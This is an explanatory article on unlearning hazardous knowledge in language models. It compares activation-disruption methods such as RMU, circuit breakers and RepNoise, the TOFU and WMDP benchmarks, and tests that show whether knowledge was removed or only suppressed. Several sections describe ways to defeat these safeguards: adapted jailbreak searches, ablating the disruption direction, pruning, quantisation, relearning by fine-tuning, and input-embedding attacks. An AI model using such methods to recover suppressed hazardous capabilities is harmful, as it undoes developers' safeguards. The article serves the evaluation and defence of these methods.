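# Unlearning by disrupting activations or ablating located weights: how the methods work and how they fail

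## What is unlearning, and how can one tell whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. European regulation gives people a right to have data about them erased, and a language model trained on an article about a private person may repeat its contents. In AI safety, the worry is mostly about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous or break into a computer network. Developers train models to refuse questions about these topics, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusal. If the knowledge were removed from the model, even a successful jailbreak could not extract it. Developers could also filter the dangerous text out of the training data,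 but for an existing model this means paying to train it again from scratch.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a small open model that many unlearning experiments use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

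Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part (for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Both parts read the current vector and add their output to it:

*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

This running sum is the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

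An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given token, and it exists only while the model processes a text. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the text. Much of the trouble with unlearning arises because a method can change the activations on a topic a great deal while changing the weights very little.

An MLP neuron is the smallest unit that researchers usually try to locate. In the simplest design, the neuron uses one set of weights to calculate from the residual stream a single number, which is how strongly it fires. It then multiplies a second set of weights by that number and adds the result to the stream. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer.

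### Two ways to make a model forget

In activation disruption, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) so that its intermediate activations on texts about the unwanted topic move far from their original values, while its activations on other texts stay the same. The disrupted activations are then useless to later layers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which steers the activations towards a fixed random vector. Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, instead train the activations to be orthogonal to their original values.

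The other family begins with localisation, a search for the neurons, weights or directions that carry a piece of knowledge or a behaviour. Weight ablation then sets the located weights or neurons to zero or scales them down. Directional ablation subtracts an activation's component along one chosen direction. Other methods edit the located weights or train only those. These methods are attractive because removing the right part should leave the rest of the model working as before. This assumes that the knowledge is stored in a separable part of the model. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) judge in their survey of the field, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that this holds only approximately in large models, where facts share parameters with much else.

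### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

Both families of methods need a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. The model's utility is how well it still performs on everything it should keep.

Unlearning usually counts as successful if the resulting model matches the one that the same training procedure would have produced without the forget set. Because training is partly random, exact unlearning requires that unlearning and retraining give the same probability distribution over models. Approximate unlearning allows a bounded difference. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that set may be at most *e*^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small δ. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. Exact unlearning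 is too expensive for large language models, and the approximate guarantee is very hard to check after the fact.

The standard is also hard to apply to hazardous knowledge, because no one can list every sentence in a web-sized corpus that helped a model learn virology. Li and colleagues used PubMed papers as their biology forget set, GitHub passages as their cybersecurity forget set, and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. The forget sets are only samples of a topic, so the method has to generalise to the rest of it.

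### TOFU

One way around the problem is to invent the knowledge. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tune a model on all 200, then use an unlearning method to try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 per cent). A second model, fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept, serves as the retrained standard and takes little compute to train.

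To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues compute a *truth ratio* for each question in the forget set. This is the average probability a model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. If a model gives the right paraphrase 0.4 and the wrong answers 0.1 on average, the ratio is 0.25, which indicates that it favors the right answer. A model that was never trained on facts about the author should favor the right answer much less, so its ratio should be a good deal higher. Maini and colleagues then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to check whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the retain-only model could come from the same distribution. The p-value of this test is the *forget quality*. Higher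 values are better, and a value below 0.05 means the test has detected a difference between the models. A high value is still weak evidence that the models are the same, particularly on the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions.

TOFU measures utility with nine scores, obtained by applying three metrics to each of three sets: the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. The benchmark combines the scores with a harmonic mean, so one very low score greatly reduces the result. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

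In the original 2024 TOFU experiments, on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, none of four simple methods reached a forget quality of 0.05, even when they had to remove only two authors. On the larger forget sets, the models that scored well on forgetting had become unusable, and some wrote gibberish. Methods have improved since, but Shankar and colleagues, who cover work up to mid-2026, found none in the families they reviewed that matched a retrained model. TOFU has become what *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed. However, Cho, Hwang and colleagues, in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*, report that forget quality depends heavily on the choice of reference answers. TOFU's invented authors are also learned in a brief round of fine-tuning at the end of training. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language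 Model Weights?*, found signs that unlearning looks more robust on facts learned that way than on facts from pretraining, which are the ones that matter for safety.

### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests knowledge that models pick up in ordinary pretraining. It has 3,668 four-choice questions, so random guessing gives 25 per cent. *ICCU* (2026) breaks the questions down as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

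WMDP is a proxy for hazardous knowledge because publishing a list of dangerous questions would itself be dangerous. Its questions cover precursors, components and topics adjacent to the hazard, and the experts who wrote them discarded any that were sensitive. Li and colleagues used 122 of the discarded biology questions as a private check. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

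According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Evaluators usually compare the model's logits for the letters A, B, C and D and take the highest as its answer, so a model cannot lower its score by refusing. To measure utility, they mostly use MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions in 57 academic subjects.

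RMU appeared to succeed on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that the model's score on the biology questions fell from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent after RMU, while its MMLU score fell by one point. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, with a fall from 70 to 26 per cent while MMLU went from 64 to 59.

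*SHRED* (2026) searched the texts that come with the benchmark for long keywords from each correct answer. It found a match for only 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity answers, against 92.9 per cent in biology, and many of the matches were coincidental. A good share of the questions therefore rests on knowledge from outside those texts. A method that erased exactly what the forget set contains should leave the cybersecurity score above chance. If a method lowers the score to chance, it has either generalised well from the forget set or damaged the model.

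### Suppression and removal

Knowledge is *suppressed* if it is still in the weights but the model does not express it. It is *removed* if it is no longer there. Deeb and Roger give removal a precise form. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Now imagine a world in which the other answer is true and the training data say so. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should not differ between the two worlds in any predictable way. In symbols, the mutual information between the answer *Y* and the unlearned weights *U*(θ) is zero:

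*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

The condition is strict, and it applies to the model's weights, not its outputs. Shankar and colleagues add a middle stage between the extremes, in which the traces inside the model have weakened but not disappeared. That description seems right, although in practice it is hard to say how weak a trace has to be before it stops mattering.

A WMDP score of 26 per cent has several possible explanations. The facts may be gone. The early layers may still retrieve the right answer while a later layer garbles it. The model may have learned to fill its activations with noise when it detects biology. Or the fine-tuning may have damaged it so badly that it can no longer handle multiple-choice questions on any subject. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, make the same point about accuracy and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text).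 Small changes to weights near the output can severely worsen both while leaving the model's internal features almost unchanged. They call forgetting reversible if brief further training restores the original performance, and irreversible if it does not. In their experiments, the usual scores were similar in the two cases.

### How the recovery tests work

One can tell whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed by trying to recover it with a method that could not have supplied it. If the model gives the answers again, the knowledge was still in its weights. Łucki and colleagues use this criterion and consider unlearning to have failed if even one such method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by updating them on data almost unrelated to the target knowledge.

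The least invasive way to test for hidden knowledge is to read answers from the model's inner layers. The logit lens converts the residual stream after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. If the letter of the correct answer leads at layer 19 but has vanished by layer 32, the model still retrieves the fact and later layers suppress it. A linear probe is a small classifier that the evaluator trains to predict answers from the activations on some of the questions, then tests on the others. If either method recovers the answers, that is good evidence of suppression. Failing to recover them is only weak evidence of removal, because both methods rely on what the model computes on a given text, and the weights can hold knowledge that the altered activations no longer bring into play. In 2024 Li and colleagues found that probes did barely better than chance on their unlearned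 models, and took this as a sign that the knowledge was more than superficially masked. Deeb and Roger pointed out that RMU models on which probes fail can still be jailbroken, and in 2025 Che and colleagues recovered suppressed knowledge to some degree from all eight methods they tried.

Another approach changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. If unlearning works by adding a disturbance, one can estimate it and remove it. The evaluator runs the original and the unlearned model on the same forget-set texts, averages the difference between their activations at each layer, and treats that as the direction of the disturbance. While the unlearned model runs, the evaluator subtracts the activation's component along that direction, giving *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*, where *h* is the activation and *r* is the direction scaled to length one. This is directional ablation, used here to undo unlearning.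 Although the direction is computed with the help of the original model, it is unlikely to reintroduce the knowledge, because a single averaged direction per layer can hardly hold the answers to a thousand separate questions. Łucki and colleagues also built a version that doesn't need the original model.

Pruning and quantisation are blunter tests of whether knowledge remains. Pruning sets weights to zero. Łucki and colleagues prune the weights that score as important on the forget set but not on general questions. Zeroing weights adds no knowledge, so if accuracy on the unlearned topic rises, the pruned weights were helping to suppress the knowledge. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits. If unlearning moved a weight by less than one rounding step, the weight can round to the same value as the original.

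Fine-tuning is the strongest test and the easiest to misread. In relearning, the evaluator trains the unlearned model a little further and measures how its score on the forgotten knowledge changes. If the training data are the forgotten facts themselves, a rise is very weak evidence that the knowledge was still there, since a model that had never known the facts would learn them too. Some researchers measure speed instead, reasoning that a fact that returns after a few steps was probably there before. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows how many steps count as suspiciously few, and that a method can be designed to slow fine-tuning down without removing any knowledge. The objection also applies to some of the reversibility experiments by Xu and colleagues, those that use the forget set for relearning. It is much weaker for the experiments that use an unrelated corpus.

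One way to test whether knowledge was only hidden is to train the model on unrelated data. A model cannot learn virology from encyclopaedia articles that contain none, so any knowledge of virology it shows after training on them was already there. But training on unrelated data is a fairly weak way to undo unlearning, and it may miss knowledge that a more targeted attempt would find.

Deeb and Roger use a held-out relearning test to tell whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden. They apply unlearning to a set of independent facts, so knowing all but one does not help with the last. They then retrain the model on one part of the set, *T*, and measure its accuracy on the rest, *V*. Retraining on *T* can be thorough and on-topic without teaching the model *V*, but it can reverse the suppression that unlearning applied to both parts. In their experiments, *T* was four groups of 157 questions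 and *V* was a fifth group of the same size. They used plain prose for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a method should remove a fact regardless of how the question is asked.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model knows 100 independent facts, and a developer applies an unlearning method to all of them. An evaluator retrains the model on 80 of the facts and tests it on the other 20 with four-choice questions, where guessing would get about 5 right. For comparison, she repeats the retraining and test with the original model and with one that never saw any of the facts.

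| Model | Right out of 20, before retraining | Right out of 20, after retraining on the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 18 |
| Unlearned | 5 | 16 |
| Never saw the facts | 5 | 5 |

The unlearned model's score on the 80 facts doesn't matter, because it has just been taught them. Its score on the other 20 rose from 5 to 16, and the bottom row shows that the 80 facts did not give those answers away. So most of the 20 were suppressed. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, here 16/18, or 89 per cent. A model that had truly lost the facts would still have a recovery rate of 5/18, or 28 per cent, by chance. Subtracting the 5 correct answers expected by chance from both scores gives (16 − 5)/(18 − 5), or 85 per cent.

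If the result had been 8 instead of 16, the evaluator could conclude very little, because a guesser's score on 20 such questions varies by about 2 in either direction and could reach 8 by luck. She could repeat the experiment with a different fifth held out each time until every fact has been held out once. A score of 5 would also be ambiguous, since it may mean that the knowledge was removed or that the retraining was too weak.

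### What makes a test mislead

Guessable questions exaggerate how much knowledge a model has recovered. If three of the four choices are implausible, a model with general knowledge but no dangerous knowledge will pick the fourth, so a model that regains its ability to reason about biology will seem to have regained the hazardous facts. Overlap between questions also exaggerates recovery in a held-out test, because training on one question teaches the model the answer to another. Deeb and Roger found both skill-based questions and questions that share information in WMDP, and they made a filtered version for their own use. Multiple-choice results are also uncertain because a model can rank the right letter highest yet write nonsense when asked to explain itself in prose.

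A model so damaged that it can barely produce a sentence scores at chance on WMDP and may stay near chance after every recovery attempt, which can be mistaken for robust unlearning. Che and colleagues guard against this with an unlearning score, which subtracts the drop in utility from the drop in WMDP accuracy and divides the result by the distance between the original model's accuracy and chance. A perfect method scores 1 and the untouched model scores 0. For RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WMDP accuracy fell by 0.44 and utility by 0.06, and the original model was 0.45 above chance, so the score is 0.84. Of the eight methods, TAR, which was designed to withstand fine-tuning, let attacks recover the least knowledge, but its utility had fallen by 0.38 and its unlearning score was 0.09. Xu and colleagues likewise count forgetting as irreversible in the strict sense only if the lasting loss is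 confined to the forget set.

Damage can also make removed knowledge look as if it was only hidden. Fine-tuning a broken model may repair its general abilities, which will raise its WMDP score along with its other scores. An evaluator who reports WMDP without MMLU cannot rule this out.

The most common error in testing is probably to stop too early. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts that quickly broke the original model but got only gibberish from the unlearned one, which they took as a sign of resilience. But the search was designed to defeat refusals, and RMU does not work by refusal. When Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU, it succeeded. One successful recovery shows that the knowledge was still there, but failed attempts, however many, show only that those attempts did not find it. Che and colleagues say that the worst behaviour found by prompting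 is a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

### Who can do what to a model

How much it matters that knowledge is suppressed rather than removed depends on who holds the model. A user of an API, the interface through which companies sell access, can send prompts and read the replies, sometimes with the token probabilities, but cannot run any of the tests on activations or weights. Li and colleagues intended RMU for this setting, where the provider unlearns the knowledge before serving the model. Suppression may be enough here if no prompt undoes it.

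Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. Customers can then change the weights without seeing them, so the relearning tests become relevant, including those that use innocent-looking data. The provider can still inspect the examples, and Li and colleagues suggest that it could run the unlearning again after the customer's training.

Anyone who has downloaded, stolen or been leaked a model's weights can do everything described above for as long as they like, with no one watching. Only removing the knowledge would be a real protection against such people, so Shankar and colleagues treat true forgetting as the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge.

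Tests that tamper with the model are useful even when the weights will never leave the company, because no one can try every prompt. Che and colleagues found that the success of fine-tuning at recovering a model's knowledge correlated with the success of prompting, and was usually higher. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might achieve.

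## How do the methods that disrupt activations work?

In refusal training, a developer trains a model on harmful requests and suitable refusals until the refusals become more probable. The internal states that lead to a harmful answer remain, and a jailbreak bypasses the refusal to reach them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that a defence should act on those states directly. Many different prompts may lead to the same harmful answer, but the model has to pass through much the same activations each time to write it. If training disrupts those activations, it should not matter which prompt the attacker used. The model also writes its answer one token at a time, so an attacker would have to keep control throughout.

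Earlier studies suggested that refusal training is shallow. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, cite ablation studies that traced safety behaviour to a small share of a model's weights, and probing studies that still found harmful capabilities inside safety-trained models. Disrupting activations was meant to damage these capabilities, which refusal training had only hidden.

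### RMU

RMU uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. At a chosen layer ℓ, let *h*(*t*) be the activation of the copy in training for token *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) that of the frozen copy. Li and colleagues define two losses:

*forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of a forget-set text*

*retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of a retain-set text*

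The bars stand for the length of a vector, so both losses are squared distances. Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. The vector *u* has length one and stays fixed during training, and *c* sets the target's length. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the original activation is (3, 4), *u* is (0.8, 0.6) and *c* is 20. The target is then (16, 12), and the forget loss starts at 13² + 8² = 233. To reach the target, training has to turn the activation and make it four times as long.

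The direction *u* is less random than it sounds. Li and colleagues draw each of its entries uniformly between 0 and 1, so all of them are positive. Two such vectors with thousands of entries have a cosine of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. (The average product of two independent entries is 1/4, the average square of one entry is 1/3, and the cosine is the ratio of the two.)

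Li and colleagues found that lengthening the activations on hazardous text in an early layer made them hard for later layers to process. They compute the loss only at layer ℓ and update only the weights of layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, which saves a lot of memory. In a 32-layer model, the other 29 layers keep their original weights. To remove hazardous knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, they alternate between the two topics with each update. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. The method is called CUT in the announcement of Li and colleagues' benchmark.

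These are the scores that Li and colleagues reported in 2024, in per cent except for MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

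None of the three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B came close. SCRUB lowered the biology score the most of the three, but only to 43.8, and it cut the MT-Bench score to 1.43, so the model could hardly hold a conversation.

RMU greatly lowered accuracy on two MMLU subjects, virology and computer security, which the average MMLU score doesn't show. Both subjects lie close to the forget sets but consist of introductory material. The choice of retain set probably explains the drop. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain sets, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles, because training on texts close to the forget set tended to restore the forgotten knowledge. When the retain set contains only general articles, nothing in the training separates harmless virology from the hazardous kind. Łucki and colleagues found that an RMU model reacts to keywords.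 Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the model distorts its activations for every token that follows.

Li and colleagues conceded that RMU, which changes only three layers, may hide knowledge more than remove it. The 2025 recovery tests by Che and colleagues also suggest this.

### Why the disrupted model talks nonsense

A partial theory of RMU comes from Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They assume that the training has succeeded, so that every token of a hazardous text has the activation *c*·*u* + ε at layer ℓ. Here ε is a small random error with mean zero and variance η in every direction. Let *g* stand for all the remaining layers and *W* for the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. Because ε is small, a linear approximation gives

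*logits ≈ W g(c·u) + W J ε*

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g* at *c*·*u*. The first term is the same for every hazardous text. All the variation comes from the second term, which is noise with covariance η *W J Jᵀ Wᵀ*. The logits therefore hold no information about the question, and the model has little confidence in any token and produces wrong or meaningless answers. A larger *c* could make the logits more random still, though Dang and colleagues note that the later layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

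The argument depends mostly on the assumption about ε. If ε is pure noise, the activations at layer ℓ contain no information about the question. In a real model, ε varies from text to text, and this variation may contain the information the later layers need to find the answer. Those layers' weights are intact, so they could use that information if someone removed *c*·*u*. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that removing a single direction from the residual stream restores much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge.

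Dang and colleagues also explain why RMU works poorly on middle or later layers. They add a fixed noise vector to an activation and measure the *noise sensitivity* of the layers after it, which is the squared change in their output divided by the squared length of the undisturbed output. In the original Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models, sensitivity falls with depth, so deeper layers need a bigger disturbance, which a fixed *c* may be too small to supply. For example, if *c* is 20, the forget loss would stretch an early-layer activation of length 5 but shrink a deeper one of length 50. They found that the forget loss fails to converge when the activation is longer than *c*.

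Their remedy, adaptive RMU, replaces *c* with β‖*h*₀‖, a constant multiple of the original activation's length. With β at 4, the two activations in the example get targets of length 20 and 200. Dang and colleagues report that this makes unlearning effective at most layers and further lowers accuracy on the forget set, without requiring more compute. The basic mechanism is unchanged, since adaptive RMU still moves the activations for every hazardous text towards the same direction *u*. Both versions are still common baselines, for instance in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

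The 2024 theory also suggests why RMU resists automated jailbreak searches. These searches improve a prompt step by step, and in a randomised model it is hard to tell which change would help. That makes attacks harder, but it can happen even if the knowledge remains, and Łucki and colleagues got round it with an adapted search.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues built on RMU but wanted to stop a model from producing harmful output of any kind, whatever it knows. Their forget set, which they call the circuit breaker set, consists of harmful replies. The retain set holds ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that already refuses well enters a refusing state when it gets a harmful request, so training on those activations would damage the refusal and leave the process that produces harmful output intact. Zou and colleagues therefore delete the requests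 and keep only the harmful replies. For Llama-3, they also add refusals to the retain set to protect the model's refusal behavior.

Circuit breakers have no fixed target vector. With *h*₀ and *h* again standing for the activations of the frozen copy and the copy in training, the losses are

*rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h₀, h))*

*retain loss = ‖h₀ − h‖*

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The two copies start out identical, so the cosine begins at 1, and training lowers it until the new activation is at right angles to the old one. For an original activation of (3, 4), both (4, −3) and (−8, 6) would do. So would (−3, −4), which points the opposite way, but ReLU gives the training no reason to go that far. Each token thus has its own set of acceptable targets, and the developer does not need to tune a length such as *c*.

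At step *t* of *T* during training, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the retain loss has weight α*t*/2*T*. Early training is almost entirely disruption, and by the end both losses have weight α/2. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues apply the losses at layers 10 and 20. They freeze the model's original weights and train LoRA adapters, small matrices that add a correction to those weights.

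Zou and colleagues also tried other targets. RMU's loss did not converge in their setting. Drawing a new random target vector at every step worked if its entries were positive but failed if they were centred on zero. This is probably because positive random vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.75 with one another, so they push the activations in a consistent direction, while vectors centred on zero cancel out. Zou and colleagues also suggested steering harmful activations towards refusal, or towards the token that ends a text, but left this to later work.

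In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers by measuring how often each model complied with harmful requests, both without an attack and under nine kinds of attack. The average compliance rate fell from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A version of Mistral trained against one attack, the older approach to robustness, averaged 31.7 per cent. MT-Bench scores fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3. The method also cut an AI agent's harmful tool use by more than 80 per cent. However, the protection depended on the training examples. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the protection carried over best to similar categories.

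They then compared the activations of the two models while each processed the opening of a harmful reply. The cosine similarity between them began to drop sharply at layer 10, before the model had generated any text of its own. The norm of the activations also often grew much larger, although no part of the loss controls it. So in practice, circuit breakers can put a large, unusual vector in the residual stream, much as RMU does by design.

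Zou and colleagues also tested an alternative that leaves the model unchanged. They trained a small classifier to recognise harmful processing from the activations and stopped the reply when it detected any. Across five settings, Mistral with the better of two classifiers complied with 14.3 per cent of harmful requests, against 11.2 per cent with circuit breakers. For Llama-3 the figures were 6.8 and 3.1 per cent. The attacks did not target the classifier, so the comparison favours it. Still, the classifier achieved most of the reduction in compliance without removing any knowledge, so low compliance under attack is weak evidence that circuit breakers remove knowledge from the model.

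In July 2024, Schwinn (2024) challenged the robustness results in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reporting a 100 per cent success rate for a modified attack that works on the model's input vectors instead of its text. Such an attack requires access to the weights, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not apply to more realistic threats. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tested circuit breakers and RMU against brief fine-tuning and adapted jailbreaks. They concluded that their own method withstands these attacks but existing methods of this type do not.

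### RepNoise

RMU and circuit breakers are designed to stop an attacker who sends prompts, while RepNoise, the method of Rosati and colleagues, is designed to stop one who has the weights and fine-tunes the model to be harmful. A good defence against this fine-tuning has to raise the number of training steps the attacker needs. It should also keep the model useful, work on harmful examples the defender never saw, and let other people fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

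The theory behind RepNoise treats fine-tuning as a path through the space of possible weights. An attacker's chance of reaching a harmful model depends on how far the starting weights are from that model, measured by the difference in loss, and on how many training paths connect the two. The defender can choose only the starting weights. Rosati and colleagues argue that the best starting weights minimise *I*(*X*; *Z*), the mutual information between harmful texts *X* and the activations *Z* that the model computes from them. If *Z* contains no information about *X*, the later layers have no information from which to produce a harmful answer.

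The obvious approach is to train the model to predict harmful text badly. According to Rosati and colleagues, this reduces what the activations reveal about the output but can leave *I*(*X*; *Z*) high, so that fine-tuning soon finds a use for the information again. They therefore add a third term, which gives

*RepNoise loss = loss on harmless text + α × noise loss − β × loss on harmful text*

The minus sign means that training increases the loss on harmful text. The noise loss measures how far the distribution of activations on harmful text is from Gaussian noise, which has the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. Training applies the noise loss at every layer.

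The training falls somewhat short of the theory, in which the activations for every text follow the same noise distribution and so reveal nothing about which text produced them. An ordinary model computes one fixed set of activations for each text, and the noise loss can only compare a whole collection of these with the noise, so the collection can look perfectly Gaussian even if each point in it still identifies its text.

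In Rosati and colleagues' 2024 experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat, RepNoise protected the model against fine-tuning attacks much better than the other methods they tried. An automatic classifier scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. After six attacks of varying strength, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. A model trained with RepNoise but without its noise term scored between 0.26 and 0.77. RepNoise lowered the MMLU score only from 0.46 to 0.45, and the defended model learned five harmless tasks as well as the original did.

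To test whether depth mattered, Rosati and colleagues repeated the defence with some layers frozen. With layers 0 to 10 frozen, the protection disappeared and harmfulness after three attacks was 0.72 to 0.73. With layers 20 to 31 frozen, it stayed between 0.10 and 0.13, so the early layers are essential. However, freezing only the last layer let one of the attacks raise the score to 0.67, which doesn't fit with the previous test, where that layer was also frozen. They say that the method is sensitive to its settings, which may be the reason.

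They also trained linear probes to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. The probes were less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original, and harmful fine-tuning did not restore their accuracy. This supports the claim that RepNoise removes some information, but the result concerns only whether a text is harmful. A model could lose that distinction and still hold the facts needed for a harmful answer.

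In the original paper's tests, RepNoise failed against stronger fine-tuning and against attacks that used harmful questions from a different dataset. The second weakness is serious because an attacker can choose which data to use. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) still classes RepNoise with the defences that eliminate harmful representations, but given those 2024 failures, this describes its aim better than its proven effect.

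| | RMU | Circuit breakers | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for unwanted activations | One fixed vector, *c*·*u* | Any vector at right angles to the original | Gaussian noise |
| Where the loss applies | One layer | Two layers (10 and 20 in Llama-3-8B) | Every layer |
| What the method should prevent | Answering questions on a hazardous topic | Completing a harmful reply | Retraining the model to be harmful |

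Success by one method's standard is weak evidence of success by another's. For example, a model with circuit breakers may still answer a multiple-choice question about virology, because choosing a letter is not a harmful reply.

### Changing the target

Later work has changed almost every part of RMU. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that earlier methods disturb activations regardless of which features they contain. This damages both harmful and harmless knowledge where they overlap, so the paper proposes disturbing activations selectively. That would address RMU's trouble with introductory virology.

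*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces RMU's random vector with one that represents a concept. With a vector for truth as the target, RMU still achieved unlearning on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, and the models also gave more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A related method in the paper improved truthfulness more. RMU evidently doesn't need a random target. Moving the activations away from their original values seems to be enough for forgetting, and the choice of target has side effects that a developer can use or may overlook.

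### Random noise augmentation

A single word from the forget set can also make an unlearned model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question, as Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) show in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in the training data. RMU trains the model to link the words of the forget set with the disrupted state, and those words then act as triggers wherever they occur.

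Random noise augmentation, the remedy Dang and colleagues propose, adds a little Gaussian noise to the model's activations on retain-set texts during training. The model has to give its usual output despite the noise, so it becomes less sensitive to the small shift that a stray forget-set word causes. Dang and colleagues report that this makes unlearned models much more reliable on harmless questions while forgetting stays about the same. Developers can combine it with RMU or with methods that train on outputs. It protects utility but doesn't try to remove knowledge more thoroughly. Dang and colleagues say that current unlearning methods hide knowledge more than they erase it.

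The same paper argues that disrupting activations and training on outputs come to much the same thing. Suppose unlearning adds a small random vector with variance μ to the activation on a forget-set text. A second-order approximation shows that the expected loss on the text rises by

*(μ/2) × Tr(H)*

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation and Tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is positive if the loss curves upwards around the original activation, as Dang and colleagues assume. Adding noise would then have the same effect as training the model to predict the text badly. The result is suggestive, but it holds only for small disturbances with an average of zero. RMU's target is a long vector that always points the same way, so the approximation fits it poorly.

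### Representation erasure by preference optimisation

REPO, a method from Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, gives harmful activations a more natural target. It pairs each prompt with a toxic continuation and a harmless one, and trains the model so that its activations on the toxic text resemble those on the harmless text. Because the logits are a linear function of the final activation, a complete match would make the model predict the same next tokens in both cases, and it would be no more likely to continue with toxic text than with harmless text.

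A second small network, the discriminator, looks at the activation for each token and guesses which kind of continuation it came from. The discriminator learns to guess well while the language model learns to make it fail. In symbols, the language model minimises

*α × retain loss − (1 − α) × discriminator loss*

and the discriminator minimises its own loss. The retain loss measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text have moved from the original ones. Without it, the model could fool the discriminator by making all its activations the same. In the experiments the discriminator reads the last transformer layer, but the training changes weights throughout the network.

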